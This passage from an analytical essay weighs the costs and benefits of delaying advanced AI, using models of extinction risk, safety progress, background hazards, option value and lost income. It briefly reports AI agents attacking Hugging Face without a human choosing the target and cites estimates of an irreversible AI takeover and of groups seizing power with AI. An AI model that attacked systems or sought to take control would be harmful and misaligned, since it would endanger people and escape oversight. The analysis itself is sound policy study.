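Both models compare using advanced AI with never using it, but most proposals for slowing AI are about when to use it. Jones's second model can be adapted to that question. Suppose that launching AI now carries a 2 percent chance of extinction, and that waiting a year means one more year of 2 percent growth before the same launch. The table shows how much the delay must lower the risk to break even.

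| What AI brings | Risk aversion | Fall in extinction risk needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% growth | 1 (log utility) | 0.70 percentage points |
| 10% growth | 2 | 0.16 percentage points |
| Infinite income | 2 | 0.25 percentage points |
| 10% growth, half the death rate | 2 | 0.62 percentage points |

With a risk aversion of 2, losing a year of growth matters little. If AI did nothing for health, a year of safety work that cut the risk of catastrophe from 2 percent to 1.8 percent would be worth the wait. If AI also halved the death rate, the year of safety work would have to cut the risk to about 1.4 percent to justify the delay. These figures count the extra year that everyone lives before facing the risk as a benefit of delay, which makes waiting look slightly better.

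The last row already includes deaths that AI would have prevented. Adding it to a separate estimate of lives lost to late cures would count those people twice.

### Deaths from lost income

Some economists argue that lost income also kills people directly, an idea the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky summed up in the title of a 1980 article, *Richer Is Safer*. People with more money can buy better food, housing and medical care, and they generally live longer. An expensive safety rule could therefore cause more deaths through lost income than it prevents. Rascoff and Revesz describe how the argument moved from academic journals to the courts. In a 1991 case about workplace safety, Judge Stephen Williams rejected a union's view that weaker regulation must be worse for workers, writing that "larger incomes enable people to lead safer lives."

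The argument depends on how much lost income leads to one death. Ralph Keeney estimated in 1990 that $7.25 million of regulatory costs in 1980 dollars, or $14.7 million in 1999 dollars, might cause one. Randall Lutter and John Morrall developed the method under the name health-health analysis, and in 1999 they and Kip Viscusi put the figure at $15 million. By their estimate, a rule that cost more than $15 million per life saved would cause more deaths than it prevented.

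Later estimates are much higher. Broughel and Viscusi (2021), in *The Mortality Cost of Expenditures*, put the figure at $108.5 million in 2019 dollars, with a range of $83.1 million to $133.8 million. In an earlier version, *Death by Regulation* (2017), they described two methods. The direct method compares incomes with death rates. The indirect method, which they prefer, starts from what people spend to protect themselves. For example, if people spend 10 cents of each extra dollar on health and safety, and $10 million of such spending prevents one death, a $100 million loss of income leads to one death.

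Broughel and Chambers (2021), in *Federal Regulation and Mortality in the 50 States*, tested the wider claim with American data from 1995 to 2014. They found that 1 percent more binding federal regulation raised their index of mortality by 0.53 to 1.35 percent. At that rate, 10 percent more regulation would raise the index by at least 5 percent, which seems too large to be the effect of the rules alone. In related work, they put the cost per death at $38.6 million, about a third of the figure in *The Mortality Cost of Expenditures*.

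Suppose that AI would add one percentage point to American growth, and that the government delays it by a year. Americans consume about $17 trillion a year in 2019 dollars, so they would have about $170 billion less to spend in each later year than they would have had. The number of deaths depends on which estimate the analyst uses:

| Estimate | Cost per death (2019 dollars) | Extra deaths a year |
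|---|---|---|
| Broughel and Viscusi | $108.5 million | 1,600 |
| Broughel and Chambers | $38.6 million | 4,400 |
| Keeney, adjusted for inflation | about $23 million | 7,400 |

At 1,600 deaths a year, the delay would lead to about 47,000 deaths over 30 years. If we count only American lives, the delay would have to lower the chance of extinction by about 1 in 7,000 to prevent as many deaths on average.

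The same method gives absurd results when AI brings explosive growth. If the American economy grew to ten times its present size, and a delay left it a quarter smaller than it would have been, the method would attribute nearly 400,000 deaths a year to the delay, about one in eight of all American deaths today. But Americans with more than seven times their present income would rarely go without medical care for lack of money. The dollar figures describe small changes around present incomes, so analysts shouldn't apply them to a transformed economy. They are also based on the United States, and in a poor country, where a small sum can pay for a vaccine or clean water, the same loss would probably cause more deaths.

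Rascoff and Revesz doubt that the method is sound even for ordinary rules. Healthy people can work more and pay less for treatment, so the link between income and health may come as much from good health raising incomes as from the reverse. Rascoff and Revesz cite a 1999 study that tried to separate the two effects and reached no clear result. Broughel and Viscusi's indirect method avoids this problem, but it assumes that health spending buys the protection people think they are paying for.

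Another objection is that spending on safety becomes someone else's income. If a rule makes factories install filters, the people who make the filters earn more and, by the same logic, should live longer. This only partly applies to a pause in AI. Companies can spend the money they save on training models on other projects or on safety researchers. But if AI would have produced more with the same workers and machines, nobody receives that missing output as income, so nothing offsets the loss.

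The number of deaths caused by slower growth also depends on who loses the money. Rascoff and Revesz remark that making Bill Gates pay $6 million to save a life is unlikely to harm his health, while the same cost could harm the health of very poor people. Delaying AI would cause few deaths if its early profits went mainly to shareholders, but many more if it would quickly have made food, housing and medical advice cheaper. They add that a government worried about such deaths could change who bears the cost instead of weakening the rule.

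An analyst who subtracts both lost income and the deaths it causes counts some of the loss twice. In the American example, the 1,600 deaths are valued at $16 billion, at $10 million per life, or about 9 percent of the $170 billion. The overlap may be larger if the analyst also subtracts deaths from delays in AI medicine, because some of the lost income would have paid for those medicines.

If a rule passes a standard cost-benefit test, there is usually no need to count the deaths caused by lost income separately. Viscusi argues this in "Efficient Risk Regulations Do Not Increase Risks", an essay in The Regulatory Review's *The Value of the Value of a Statistical Life* (2020). A rule that passes costs no more than about $10 million for each life it saves, so if $108.5 million of lost income causes one death, the rule saves at least ten lives for each death it causes. Broughel objects in the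 same collection that the value of a statistical life reflects what people want over their own lifetimes and neglects later generations. His objection has more force for AI than for most rules, because a lasting rise in growth would mostly benefit people who are not yet born.

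## Dangers that better AI could reduce

While AI development slows, countries could still fight a nuclear war, somebody could release an engineered virus, or scientists could invent a weapon that nobody yet foresees. Bostrom expects that a superintelligence under human control could help countries avoid war and counter new bioweapons. If he is right, slowing AI would delay that protection.

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom distinguished two kinds of danger. State risk builds up with the time people spend in a dangerous situation, such as living with large nuclear arsenals. Step risk comes from making a particular advance, such as launching the first superintelligence, and doesn't grow with time. A delay can lower the step risk of AI if researchers use the time well, but it also adds to state risk.

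### The simplest model of waiting

Binder (2021) reduced this trade-off to three numbers. The background hazard, h, is the yearly chance of extinction from causes other than AI. The catastrophe probability, p, is the chance that launching superintelligence now would cause extinction. The rate of safety progress, r, is the share of the remaining p that safety work removes each year. Binder assumes that a successful launch ends all other extinction risk and considers only whether humanity survives, so ordinary deaths while the launch is delayed don't count.

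If people launch after t years, humanity survives with probability:

e^(−ht) × (1 − p)

The first factor is the chance of lasting until the launch, and the second is the chance that the launch goes well, using the value p has reached by then. Waiting lowers p by r × p per year. It also adds a chance h of extinction from another cause. That is a loss only if the launch would have succeeded, so its cost is h × (1 − p). Waiting therefore pays as long as:

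r × p > h × (1 − p)

Gan calls this comparison safety versus exposure. The best time to launch is when the two sides are equal, which happens at:

p = h / (h + r)

Suppose other dangers have a 0.1 percent chance of destroying humanity each year (h), and the risk of catastrophe from launching AI starts at 10 percent (p) and falls by 20 percent a year (r). At first, waiting lowers launch risk by 2 percentage points a year and adds 0.09 points of risk from other dangers. Waiting remains worthwhile until launch risk has fallen to about 0.5 percent, which takes 15 years. Waiting that long raises humanity's chance of survival from 90 percent to 98 percent.

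If h is 1 percent instead, the best launch risk is 4.8 percent. The best wait is less than four years, and the chance of survival rises only to 92 percent.

| Background hazard per year | Rate of safety progress | Best launch risk | Wait if the risk starts at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5% | 2.0% | 33 years |
| 0.1% | 20% | 0.5% | 15 years |
| 0.1% | 50% | 0.2% | 8 years |
| 1% | 5% | 16.7% | none |
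| 1% | 20% | 4.8% | 3.7 years |
| 1% | 50% | 2.0% | 3.3 years |

In this model, a permanent ban is never best if h stays constant, because some other disaster eventually kills everyone. But if h is 0.1 percent a year, humanity has an 82 percent chance of lasting 200 years and a 10 percent chance of lasting 2,300 years. Its chance of surviving an immediate launch with a 90 percent catastrophe probability is also 10 percent. A 200-year ban would therefore be far better than that launch if researchers had made AI safe by the end of it.

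The assumption that a successful launch ends every other danger favours speed. If AI removes only part of the background hazard, h in the formula should be only that part, because people face the rest whether they wait or not. If AI would cut the hazard from 0.1 percent to 0.05 percent, the best launch risk in the first example falls from 0.5 percent to about 0.25 percent. If the world would be more dangerous after a successful launch than before it, waiting always gives a better chance of survival.

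A government may also care more about its own survival than about humanity's. Binder suggests that a country threatened by nuclear war might use a hazard close to 1 percent even in fairly peaceful times. With r at 20 percent, that government would launch at a risk of 4.8 percent, almost ten times the 0.5 percent that is best for humanity at a hazard of 0.1 percent. Publishing a safety technique could then backfire. If a careful group kept the technique to itself, it might be ready to launch at 0.5 percent while the government's system was still above 4.8 percent. If the group published it, the government's risk might fall below 4.8 percent, and the government might launch first. *Safeguarding the Safeguards* (2023) describes the same problem as a "dangerous valley", in which a system is safe enough for its developer to want to deploy it but still too dangerous for society.

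### Comparing AI with the other dangers

*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) compares the two sides using estimates from the philosopher Toby Ord's 2020 book *The Precipice*. Ord estimates existential risk, which includes extinction and any other permanent loss of humanity's potential. He puts the risk over a century at about 1 in 1,000 each for nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage, and at about 1 in 10,000 each for natural pandemics and all natural causes together. These risks add up to about 0.003 percent a year.

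McAleese guessed that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50 percent chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of safety research would lower that chance by one percentage point. On these numbers, a year of delay would remove about 300 times as much risk as it added. Even a 1,000-year delay would add little state risk, the risk that accumulates with time.

The step risks from other technologies are much larger. Ord estimates the risk this century at 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics, 1 in 30 from unforeseen dangers of human activity and 1 in 50 from other human-made dangers. McAleese combines these into about 8 percent, close to Ord's 10 percent for AI. An aligned superintelligence might help people develop these other technologies safely. McAleese therefore concludes that delaying AI tends to lower total risk if AI is more dangerous than the other threats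 combined, and to raise it if AI is less dangerous.

Comparing the totals can be misleading, because the decision depends on how much each risk changes in a year. An 8 percent risk spread evenly over a century is about 0.09 percent a year, while McAleese estimates that a year of safety work removes a full percentage point of risk. A year's delay therefore removes more than ten times as much risk as it adds, even though the totals are nearly equal. The result would reverse only if the other dangers were concentrated in the next few years, or if safety progress were far slower than McAleese guessed.

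Safety progress may well slow as researchers use up the easier improvements. McAleese assumes that the risk falls by one percentage point a year, so going from 2 percent to 1 percent takes as long as going from 50 percent to 49 percent. If the risk instead falls each year by 2 percent of its current level, Binder's formula implies that it is best to launch when the risk reaches about 4 percent, given a hazard of 0.09 percent. McAleese also expects diminishing returns at some point, and doesn't recommend a delay of centuries once step risks are included.

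Hurrying AI so that it comes first and can help with the other dangerous technologies, as supporters of speed sometimes recommend, leaves less time to make it safe. McAleese discusses another option, differential technological development, in which governments slow dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones. They could then delay AI without facing the other dangers unprepared. Leading biologists have already proposed restricting a dangerous technology in this way. In 2024 they called for a halt to work on "mirror bacteria", synthetic organisms that immune systems might fail to recognise (ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins, 2025, *Extinction of the human species*).

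Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, make a broader case for speed. Suppose the danger in any year depends on how advanced technology is, and the most dangerous stage lasts 20 years with a risk of 0.1 percent a year. The total risk is then about 2 percent. If all technology advances twice as fast, the stage lasts ten years and the total risk falls to about 1 percent. Richer societies are also willing to spend more on safety, which lowers the yearly risk.

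The argument works only if every relevant technology speeds up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which riskier technology accelerates while protective measures improve on a fixed schedule, making survival impossible where it had been possible. Their result doesn't settle whether AI alone should go faster, because AI could speed up pathogen design more than vaccines, or the reverse. Speed also has little benefit for step risks if each new technology carries the same risk whenever people develop it. Reaching AI sooner then helps only if AI makes the later steps safer. And if the dangerous stage never ends, a faster pace can't prevent an eventual catastrophe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner note the philosopher David Thorstad's complaint that people have mostly asserted that this "time of perils" will end, without defending the claim well.

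### How well anyone knows the background risk

Our species has survived for at least 200,000 years, which is some evidence that the risk of natural extinction is low. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) calculates that if the yearly chance of natural extinction were 1 in 87,000, humans would have had only about a 10 percent chance of lasting that long, so the true figure is probably lower. The longer record of the genus *Homo* suggests a yearly chance below 1 in 870,000. This method doesn't work for engineered viruses, which have no comparable history.

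For those, analysts rely on judgement. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for subject experts and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. The median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6 percent, and the median superforecaster put it at 1 percent, according to the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. Subtracting their estimates for AI, about 3 percent and 0.38 percent, leaves roughly 3 percent and 0.6 percent for all other causes.

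| Estimate | Risk from causes other than AI | Per year | Best launch risk at r = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snyder-Beattie and colleagues, natural causes only | below 1 in 870,000 a year | below 0.0001% | below 0.0006% |
| Superforecasters | about 0.6% by 2100 | 0.008% | 0.04% |
| Subject experts | about 3% by 2100 | 0.04% | 0.2% |
| Ord's figures, combined | about 9% in a century | 0.09% | 0.45% |

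All of these estimates are far below a background hazard of 1 percent a year, which would mean a 63 percent chance of extinction within a century. In every row, the best launch risk is below half a percent. If safety work lowers the catastrophe probability by about 20 percent a year, protection against other extinction risks can't justify launching a superintelligence with a catastrophe probability of several percent. That would require much slower safety progress, roughly 1 or 2 percent a year, and a background hazard as high as Ord believes.

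The estimates disagree even more about particular dangers. Superforecasters put the chance of extinction from engineered pathogens by 2100 at about 0.01 percent. Ord's figure for existential catastrophe from engineered pandemics, the highest on his list after AI, is more than 300 times as high. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) calculates from the tournament that superforecasters see a 0.9 percent chance of extinction from everything except engineered pandemics, including AI. Superforecasters also consider nuclear war about seven times as likely as engineered pathogens to cause extinction, whereas Ord ranks engineered pandemics as the greater risk.

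Ord's numbers have many critics. *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)* argues that he doesn't adequately support his figure for engineered pandemics, and *Critical Review of The Precipice* argues that engineered pandemics and AI are both much less likely to cause a catastrophe than he says. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins think robust likelihood estimates aren't possible for engineered pathogens. They consider nuclear war unlikely to cause extinction directly, although one group of modellers estimates that a war between Russia and the United States could kill more than five billion people, mostly through famine. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins also think technologies not yet developed may be the greatest direct risk, and those are the hardest to estimate.

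Estimates also depend on the format in which people answer. In a separate public survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, people who answered in odds, such as 1 in 10,000, gave estimates about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. Experts and superforecasters are probably less sensitive to wording, but nobody knows by how much. The experts were also unusual in that about 42 percent had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which pays special attention to extinction risk.

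Very low estimates can be unreliable too. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) point out in *Probing the Improbable* that a calculated probability holds only if the calculation is correct. Suppose an argument puts a risk at one in a billion, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is wrong, and the risk is 1 in 1,000 if it is. The overall risk is then about one in a million, a thousand times the calculated figure. An analyst who sets h close to zero because nobody can describe how extinction would happen ignores the chance that this reasoning is wrong.

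The hazard also changes over time, so a constant h is a simplification. In *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord judges that nuclear risk has risen since he wrote his book, because of the war in Ukraine, the likely end of arms limits and a collapse in funding for arms control work. He thinks climate risk has fallen, partly because scientists have become more confident that extreme warming is unlikely. Governments can also lower h without superintelligence.

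### Whether AI protects people yet

Most of the protection in these models comes from AI that doesn't exist. Existing systems offer some evidence about whether better AI tends to help defenders more than attackers.

Computer security offers the best example of how better AI could reduce danger, because AI already does useful work there. In August 2025 seven teams competed in the final of the AI Cyber Challenge, run by the American defence research agency DARPA. Their automated systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted in widely used software and fixed 43 of them. They also found 18 real flaws. Such tools could make software much safer if its owners use them.

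Attackers can use the same ability to find flaws, and they need only one machine whose owner hasn't installed the fix. In May 2025 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expected AI to make intrusions more effective and more frequent up to 2027, and to widen the gap between organisations that keep up and those that don't. The International AI Safety Report of February 2026, written by an international group of experts, left open whether attackers or defenders would gain more. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which added the danger of attacks in which no human attacker chooses the target.

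During a pause in training, software owners could keep fixing flaws with existing tools while attackers went without the next generation of models. That could favour defenders, who need time to install fixes, unless attackers obtained stronger models from developers who hadn't paused. Even a serious cyberattack would rarely threaten human survival, so most of the harm from losing cyber defences counts as lost income rather than as part of the background hazard.

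Some of the most promising biological defences don't need superintelligence. Ord describes metagenomic sequencing, which reads all the genetic material in a sample and can reveal an unknown virus before doctors know what to look for. Laboratories could run it on airport wastewater and watch for a sequence that is becoming exponentially more common. Better ventilation and germ-killing ultraviolet light would reduce the spread of almost any airborne disease, and neither helps anyone build a weapon. During Covid, several vaccines were ready within a year, although experts had expected them to take at least two. Governments could expand all of these during a pause in AI, and the protection forgone would then be only what better AI would have added.

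AI could help vaccine research a good deal by predicting the shapes of proteins. Ord notes that biologists had determined the structures of about 50,000 proteins when he wrote *The Precipice*, and that DeepMind's AlphaFold has since predicted 200 million. But faster progress in biology can also create dangers faster than people learn to control them, and language models may help people with little training make pathogens. Longterm Wiki, a machine-written reference site and therefore a weak source, reports a survey in which experts thought AI capabilities would raise the yearly chance of an epidemic from 0.3 percent to 1.5 percent.

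An epidemic on that scale wouldn't normally end humanity, so Binder's model doesn't count it. Suppose a pandemic like Covid, which killed more than 25 million people, happened once every 50 years and better AI would halve the deaths. A one-year delay would then lead to 250,000 extra deaths on average. Lowering the chance of extinction by about 0.003 percentage points would save as many lives on average.

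The evidence is weakest for war, and no existing AI system has been shown to be able to prevent one. Bostrom suggests that superintelligence could advise leaders on the consequences of their decisions, but ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins warn that AI could also contribute to military escalation.

Protection may also arrive after the danger. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion (2025)* gives the example of a small group that uses moderately advanced AI to seize control of a country or an AI company. If the group succeeds, a later superintelligence can't easily restore the balance of power, because the group will control it. AI could also disrupt public debate before anyone can use it to repair the damage. Speeding up AI wouldn't protect people from such dangers unless the protective abilities came first.

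### When AI raises the background risk

The background risk of death may rise as AI improves. Bostrom worries that systems just short of human-level general intelligence could spread the ability to make bioweapons, control vast swarms of drones, destabilise politics or raise international tensions enough to cause a major war. He expects any sudden change in death rates around that time to be an increase, because new medicines take years to spread. This is one reason he would keep a pause short once such systems exist.

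Suppose those systems raise the hazard from 0.1 percent to 0.5 percent a year, with r still at 20 percent and p at 10 percent. The best launch risk then rises to 2.4 percent, the best wait falls from 15 years to about seven, and humanity's chance of survival falls from 98 percent to 94 percent. Once the dangerous systems are in use, the higher hazard is a reason to hurry toward a superintelligence that could control it, but before then it is a reason to wait without building them.

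Pausing earlier could slow safety research, because researchers may learn more from stronger systems. In Binder's model, the chance of survival depends only on the ratio of the background hazard, h, to the rate of safety progress, r. If stronger systems made both five times as large, the chance of survival would return to 98 percent. The case for pausing before near-human AI therefore depends on whether such AI would increase the hazard by a larger factor than it would speed up safety research.

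Governments might also be able to reduce the danger from existing models during a pause by restricting them. In Gan's analysis, a deployed model poses some danger every month, and training a stronger one adds a separate danger with each advance. If companies slow down but do no extra safety research, people spend more months exposed to each model and still face every advance, so the total danger rises. A pause also prolongs exposure if it leaves a risky model available to everyone. Withdrawing that model, or blocking its most dangerous uses, would reduce the exposure, though customers would lose some of the service they already have.

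## How much risk a delay removes

A delay can lower the probability of catastrophe if people use the extra time for safety work or discover a danger before taking an irreversible step, but the delay alone does not make AI safer.

Without such work, slowing down can raise the risk. Suppose developers will release ten increasingly strong models on the way to superintelligence. Each release carries a 1 percent chance of catastrophe (step risk), and each month with a model in use carries a 0.1 percent chance (state risk). With a release every three months, the ten releases add about 10 percent and the 30 months about 3 percent, or about 13 percent in total. With a release every six months, the releases still add about 10 percent, but the 60 months add about 6 percent, or about 16 percent in total. The slower schedule is safer only if the extra 30 months of safety work lower both kinds of risk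 by more than about a fifth.

Gan gets a similar result for a rule that cuts capability research to about 8 percent of a company's compute and raises safety research to 25 percent. If the safety research achieves nothing, the rule adds 5.4 percentage points to the probability of catastrophe, because the company spends 30 months instead of 18 among dangerous models.

### From months of research to lower risk

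Gan treats safety knowledge as a stock that builds up over time and protects people against every later model. The hazard at any moment is:

hazard = (state risk of the current model + step risk of the current advance) × e^(−S)

S is the amount of safety knowledge, and the hazard halves each time S rises by 0.69. The company divides its compute among customers, capability research and safety research. S grows faster when safety research gets more compute, but with diminishing returns. Raising safety research's share from 5 percent to 100 percent would make researchers learn about safety only 2.7 times as fast. Gan assumes that half of what a company normally learns about safety needs no dedicated compute, for example because staff learn from watching models that customers already use.

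The AI Futures Project offered a set of numbers "for the sake of example" and described itself as highly uncertain. The example covers the period from an AI that fully automates software engineering to one that beats the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months and carries a 75 percent chance of an irreversible AI takeover. If outside assessors estimated each company's risk and the government capped it, the chance would fall to about 40 percent.

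To turn these guesses into a rate of safety progress, Gan assumes that the cap would work like a 12-month pause at the start. A 75 percent chance of catastrophe corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 1.39, and a 40 percent chance to 0.51. The months of waiting add 0.02, so a year of research would have to cut the hazard from 1.39 to 0.49. Each month of research would then have to remove 8.3 percent of all later hazard.

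That amounts to 64 percent a year, more than three times the 20 percent a year in the earlier examples of waiting. The rate comes from two guesses about the future and Gan's assumption about how they are connected, not from observation. If the AI Futures Project had guessed 60 percent instead of 40, the same method would give 3.6 percent a month. The starting risk is also unusually high. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers report medians of 5 to 10 percent.

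### Keeping a risk cap and a deadline

A government that slows AI may want to promise that the danger will stay below some limit and that the delay won't let a rival overtake. Gan studies whether it can keep both promises. The limit is a hazard of about 1.6 percent a month for each of three companies, or 4.9 percent combined. To keep the second promise, no level of capability may arrive more than 12 months later than it would at full speed, because the AI Futures Project thinks a rival would need about a year to catch up.

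At full speed, the hazard starts at about 0.5 percent a month and exceeds the cap after 13 months. Three quarters of the total danger falls in the last three months, so the final model is the hardest to make safe. Without any safety knowledge, the hazard from merely having it in the world would be 57 times the cap, and researchers would have to halve it 5.8 times. If all compute went to safety research, each halving would take 2.9 months. The minimum time is therefore:

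months needed = 17.2 / a

Here a is the productivity of safety research divided by 8.3 percent a month. The government has 30 months, the 18 that development takes at full speed plus 12 of delay. If a is below 0.57, the safety work takes longer than 30 months and no rule can keep both promises. Productivity of 3.6 percent a month makes a a little over 0.4, and 20 percent a year makes it about 0.2, both below 0.57.

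A company that put all its compute into safety research would never build the final model, so it needs a productivity somewhat above this minimum. Gan proposes that the company spend the first year entirely on safety research and then follow the full-speed development path a year late. Gan assumes that a company's compute doubles every six months, so after a year it has four times as much and can do the same capability research with an eighth of its compute instead of half. The other seven eighths go to safety research. This keeps both promises if a is at least 0.69. For values of a between 0.57 and 0.69, Gan neither finds a policy that works nor rules one out.

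At a productivity of 0.69, the policy leaves an 8 percent chance of catastrophe, compared with 75 percent at full speed. The 75 percent was calculated with a productivity of 1, so this comparison slightly understates the gain. With a productivity of 1, the policy would leave a 2 percent chance.

The cost is 13 percent of the value that customers would have received from AI services over five years. Customers would get nothing at all for the first 30 months. The five-year loss looks small only because compute keeps growing, so that most of the value comes late in the period. Companies can choose cheaper versions if safety research is more productive:

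| Policy | Lowest productivity that keeps both promises | Catastrophe risk at a productivity of 1 | Services lost over five years | Services lost over two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | none | 75% | 0% | 0% |
| Learn for 12 months, then use all spare compute for safety | 0.69 | 2% | 13% | 100% |
| Learn for 12 months, then use 5% for safety | 1.08 | 9% | 4.7% | 51% |
| Learn for 7.5 months, then use 40% for safety | 1.00 | 8% | 4.1% | 52% |

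Gan reports the lost services and the risk side by side, without converting one into the other. The loss covers only what customers would have gained from the company's services. Every level of capability arrives up to a year late, so the cures and protection that depend on it arrive late too.

A government seems unlikely to cut off every AI user for two and a half years, so the less disruptive versions are more realistic. Those versions depend on safety research being about as productive as the AI Futures Project's guesses imply. If it were half as productive and the government insisted on the cap, a company that simply slowed down whenever it reached the cap would finish 25 months late instead of 12. At a quarter of the productivity, it would finish 52 months late.

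The policy also depends on early research remaining useful for later models. If half of the knowledge from that research became useless as models grew stronger, even the version with the most safety research would need a productivity above 1.

A monthly cap on the hazard can still allow a high total risk. A hazard that stayed at 4.9 percent a month for 30 months would add up to a 77 percent chance of catastrophe. The risk is much lower under Gan's policies because the hazard is far below the cap most of the time. Gan used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra and write the simulations. He presents the figures as consequences of the AI Futures Project's judgments, not as estimates.

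### When a month is worth most

The value of a month's pause also depends on when it starts. In Gan's model, each month lowers the cumulative hazard by roughly:

monthly gain in S × hazard still ahead − hazard while waiting

At the start, this is 0.086 × 1.39 − 0.002, or about 0.117, which lowers the catastrophe probability from 75 percent to about 72 percent. The gain then shrinks, because less danger remains to prevent and the models in use become more dangerous. After about 16 months, a pause with the usual amount of safety research adds more risk than it removes. A 12-month pause at the very start that moved compute from capability research to safety research would cut the probability to 15 percent.

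The AI Futures Project wants most of the slowdown to come late, when it argues that moving too fast is riskiest and researchers could use much smarter AI systems to help make the next ones safe. It criticises fixed compute shares for slowing development mostly at low levels of capability, where extra time is worth less. Bostrom divides safety progress into phases with different speeds and also finds that a later pause can be worth more.

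Gan tests this idea by letting safety research become three times as productive by the end of the period. An immediate pause is still best, because knowledge gained early protects people against more models. Waiting helps noticeably only if half of the early knowledge also becomes useless. In that case, the best time to start is after about nine months, which leaves a 27 percent chance of catastrophe, compared with 30 percent for an immediate pause. Both are much lower than 75 percent, so in this model pausing before the final months matters more than the exact start date.

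A pause can reduce risk even if nobody learns anything during it, because a company acquires more compute while it waits. It then passes through the most dangerous levels of capability faster, so people spend less time exposed to them. In Gan's scenario, a 12-month pause at the start would lower the probability of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points. A pause that started after about 13 months would raise it, because people would spend the year with a dangerous model. The benefit also disappears if catching up rapidly makes each advance more dangerous, which is the worry about an overhang.

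### Learning before an irreversible step

Safety work makes a system less dangerous. Waiting can also reveal how dangerous it is, which helps if people can still decide not to build it. Economists call the benefit of keeping that choice open "option value."

Suppose a new AI system has a 90 percent chance of being safe and worth 20 units to society, and a 10 percent chance of being dangerous, in which case society loses 100. Launching it now is worth 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 100 = 8 units on average. Waiting a year lowers the value of a safe system from 20 to 19, but people might discover any danger in that time and cancel the launch.

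| What people discover in the year | Value of launching now | Value of waiting a year |
|---|---|---|
| Any danger that exists | 8 | 17.1 |
| Half of the dangers | 8 | 12.1 |
| Nothing | 8 | 7.1 |

Waiting a year is worthwhile if it gives people at least a 9 percent chance of detecting a dangerous system, assuming they never reject a safe one by mistake. The required chance is low because deploying a dangerous system would do much more harm than waiting a year.

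The result changes if people can reverse the launch. If they could withdraw a dangerous system after losing only 5 units, launching now would be worth 17.5 on average, more than waiting a year would be, even if that year revealed every danger. Early release therefore suits most drugs and ordinary software better than it suits superintelligence.

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models a society that learns about a technology's harms as time passes. Waiting gives up some of the benefits but avoids harm that can't be undone, so the best policy can be to delay adoption. Joshua Gans (2025) models learning through use. If harms show up only once a technology is in use, people learn little by waiting and put off what they would have learned from using it.

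*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a company that can expand a technology but never shrink it. The company and its regulator learn both as the technology grows and as time passes, and some side effects become visible only after enough growth and enough time. The company may know more than the regulator. It may also be too eager to expand, either because others suffer part of the harm or because it captures an unusually large share of the gains.

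Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend an adaptive speed limit, under which the regulator caps the technology's size at each date and adjusts the cap as it learns more. The regulator sets the cap at the size it would choose if it controlled the technology itself. If the company expands to the cap, society gets what the regulator wanted. If the company stays below it, it has probably learned something worrying, and its caution protects everyone. So the regulator does at least as well as if it ran the technology itself, without needing to know what the company knows. Koh and Sanguanmoo also show that, of all the policies with this guarantee, only the speed limit never gives the regulator a reason to abandon it later.

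The guarantee is only relative to what the regulator could achieve using its own information, so a regulator who learns very little can still set a bad limit. The model also assumes that the company is never more cautious than society would want, and that the regulator can observe how far the company has expanded and can stop it. These are large assumptions for AI, where a company can use a powerful model internally before anyone outside knows what it can do.

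Koh and Sanguanmoo add that slower expansion also allows more time to build laws and develop safety measures. In their model, a dangerous technology can become safe over time, but this happens more slowly the larger it has grown. This is a reason to slow down before a technology becomes widespread, while its harms are easier to fix.

Waiting for more information has option value only if governments and companies might act differently because of what they learn. The tools for stopping development therefore have to exist before the warning arrives. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, calls creating them "building the brakes". In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, he considers the case for having this option quite strong, though he is unsure whether many actual restraints would do more good than harm.

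### Putting a money value on lower risk

Once analysts have estimated how much a delay lowers the risk, they can value the delay as they would other safety measures. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts from the usual American value of $10 million per statistical life. At that value, a person would pay $100,000 to avoid a 1 percent chance of death, which is more than a year's GDP per person (about $85,000). He notes that during Covid, Americans gave up about 4 percent of a year's GDP when facing a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 percent.

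How much to spend depends on how much the spending lowers the risk. In Jones's main example, AI carries a one-time 1 percent risk of extinction in ten years, and spending can remove at most half of it. Spending a full year's GDP would lower the risk by a quarter of a percentage point, half of that maximum. He calculates that the country should spend 15.8 percent of GDP a year for ten years, which would lower the risk to 0.67 percent.

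Because nobody knows the right inputs, Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different values. The total risk ranged from 0 to 2 percent, and the share of it that spending could remove ranged from none to all. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1 percent of GDP a year. It was at least 1 percent in 65 percent of the simulations and zero in 33 percent, where the risk was tiny or spending hardly reduced it. These results count only people already alive. Gilson (2026), in an article for Stanford's business school, puts 1 percent of GDP at more than $310 billion a year and quotes Jones as saying the right amount is "way bigger than anything we're spending now".

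The exact percentages are doubtful, however. In the main example, spending a full year's GDP lowers the risk by a quarter of a percentage point. At $10 million a life, that is worth $25,000 per person, but it costs $85,000. Jones still recommends heavy spending, apparently because his equations count the effect of ten years of spending but only one year of the consumption that people give up to pay for it. If all ten years of lost consumption are counted, the best amount to spend in the main example is zero. Spending becomes worthwhile when the total risk exceeds about 2.4 percent, and at a risk of 5 percent the best amount is about 8 percent of GDP a year. Jones's conclusion that society should spend far more on safety therefore holds for people who accept the researchers' median estimates, but not for those who think the risk is 1 percent.

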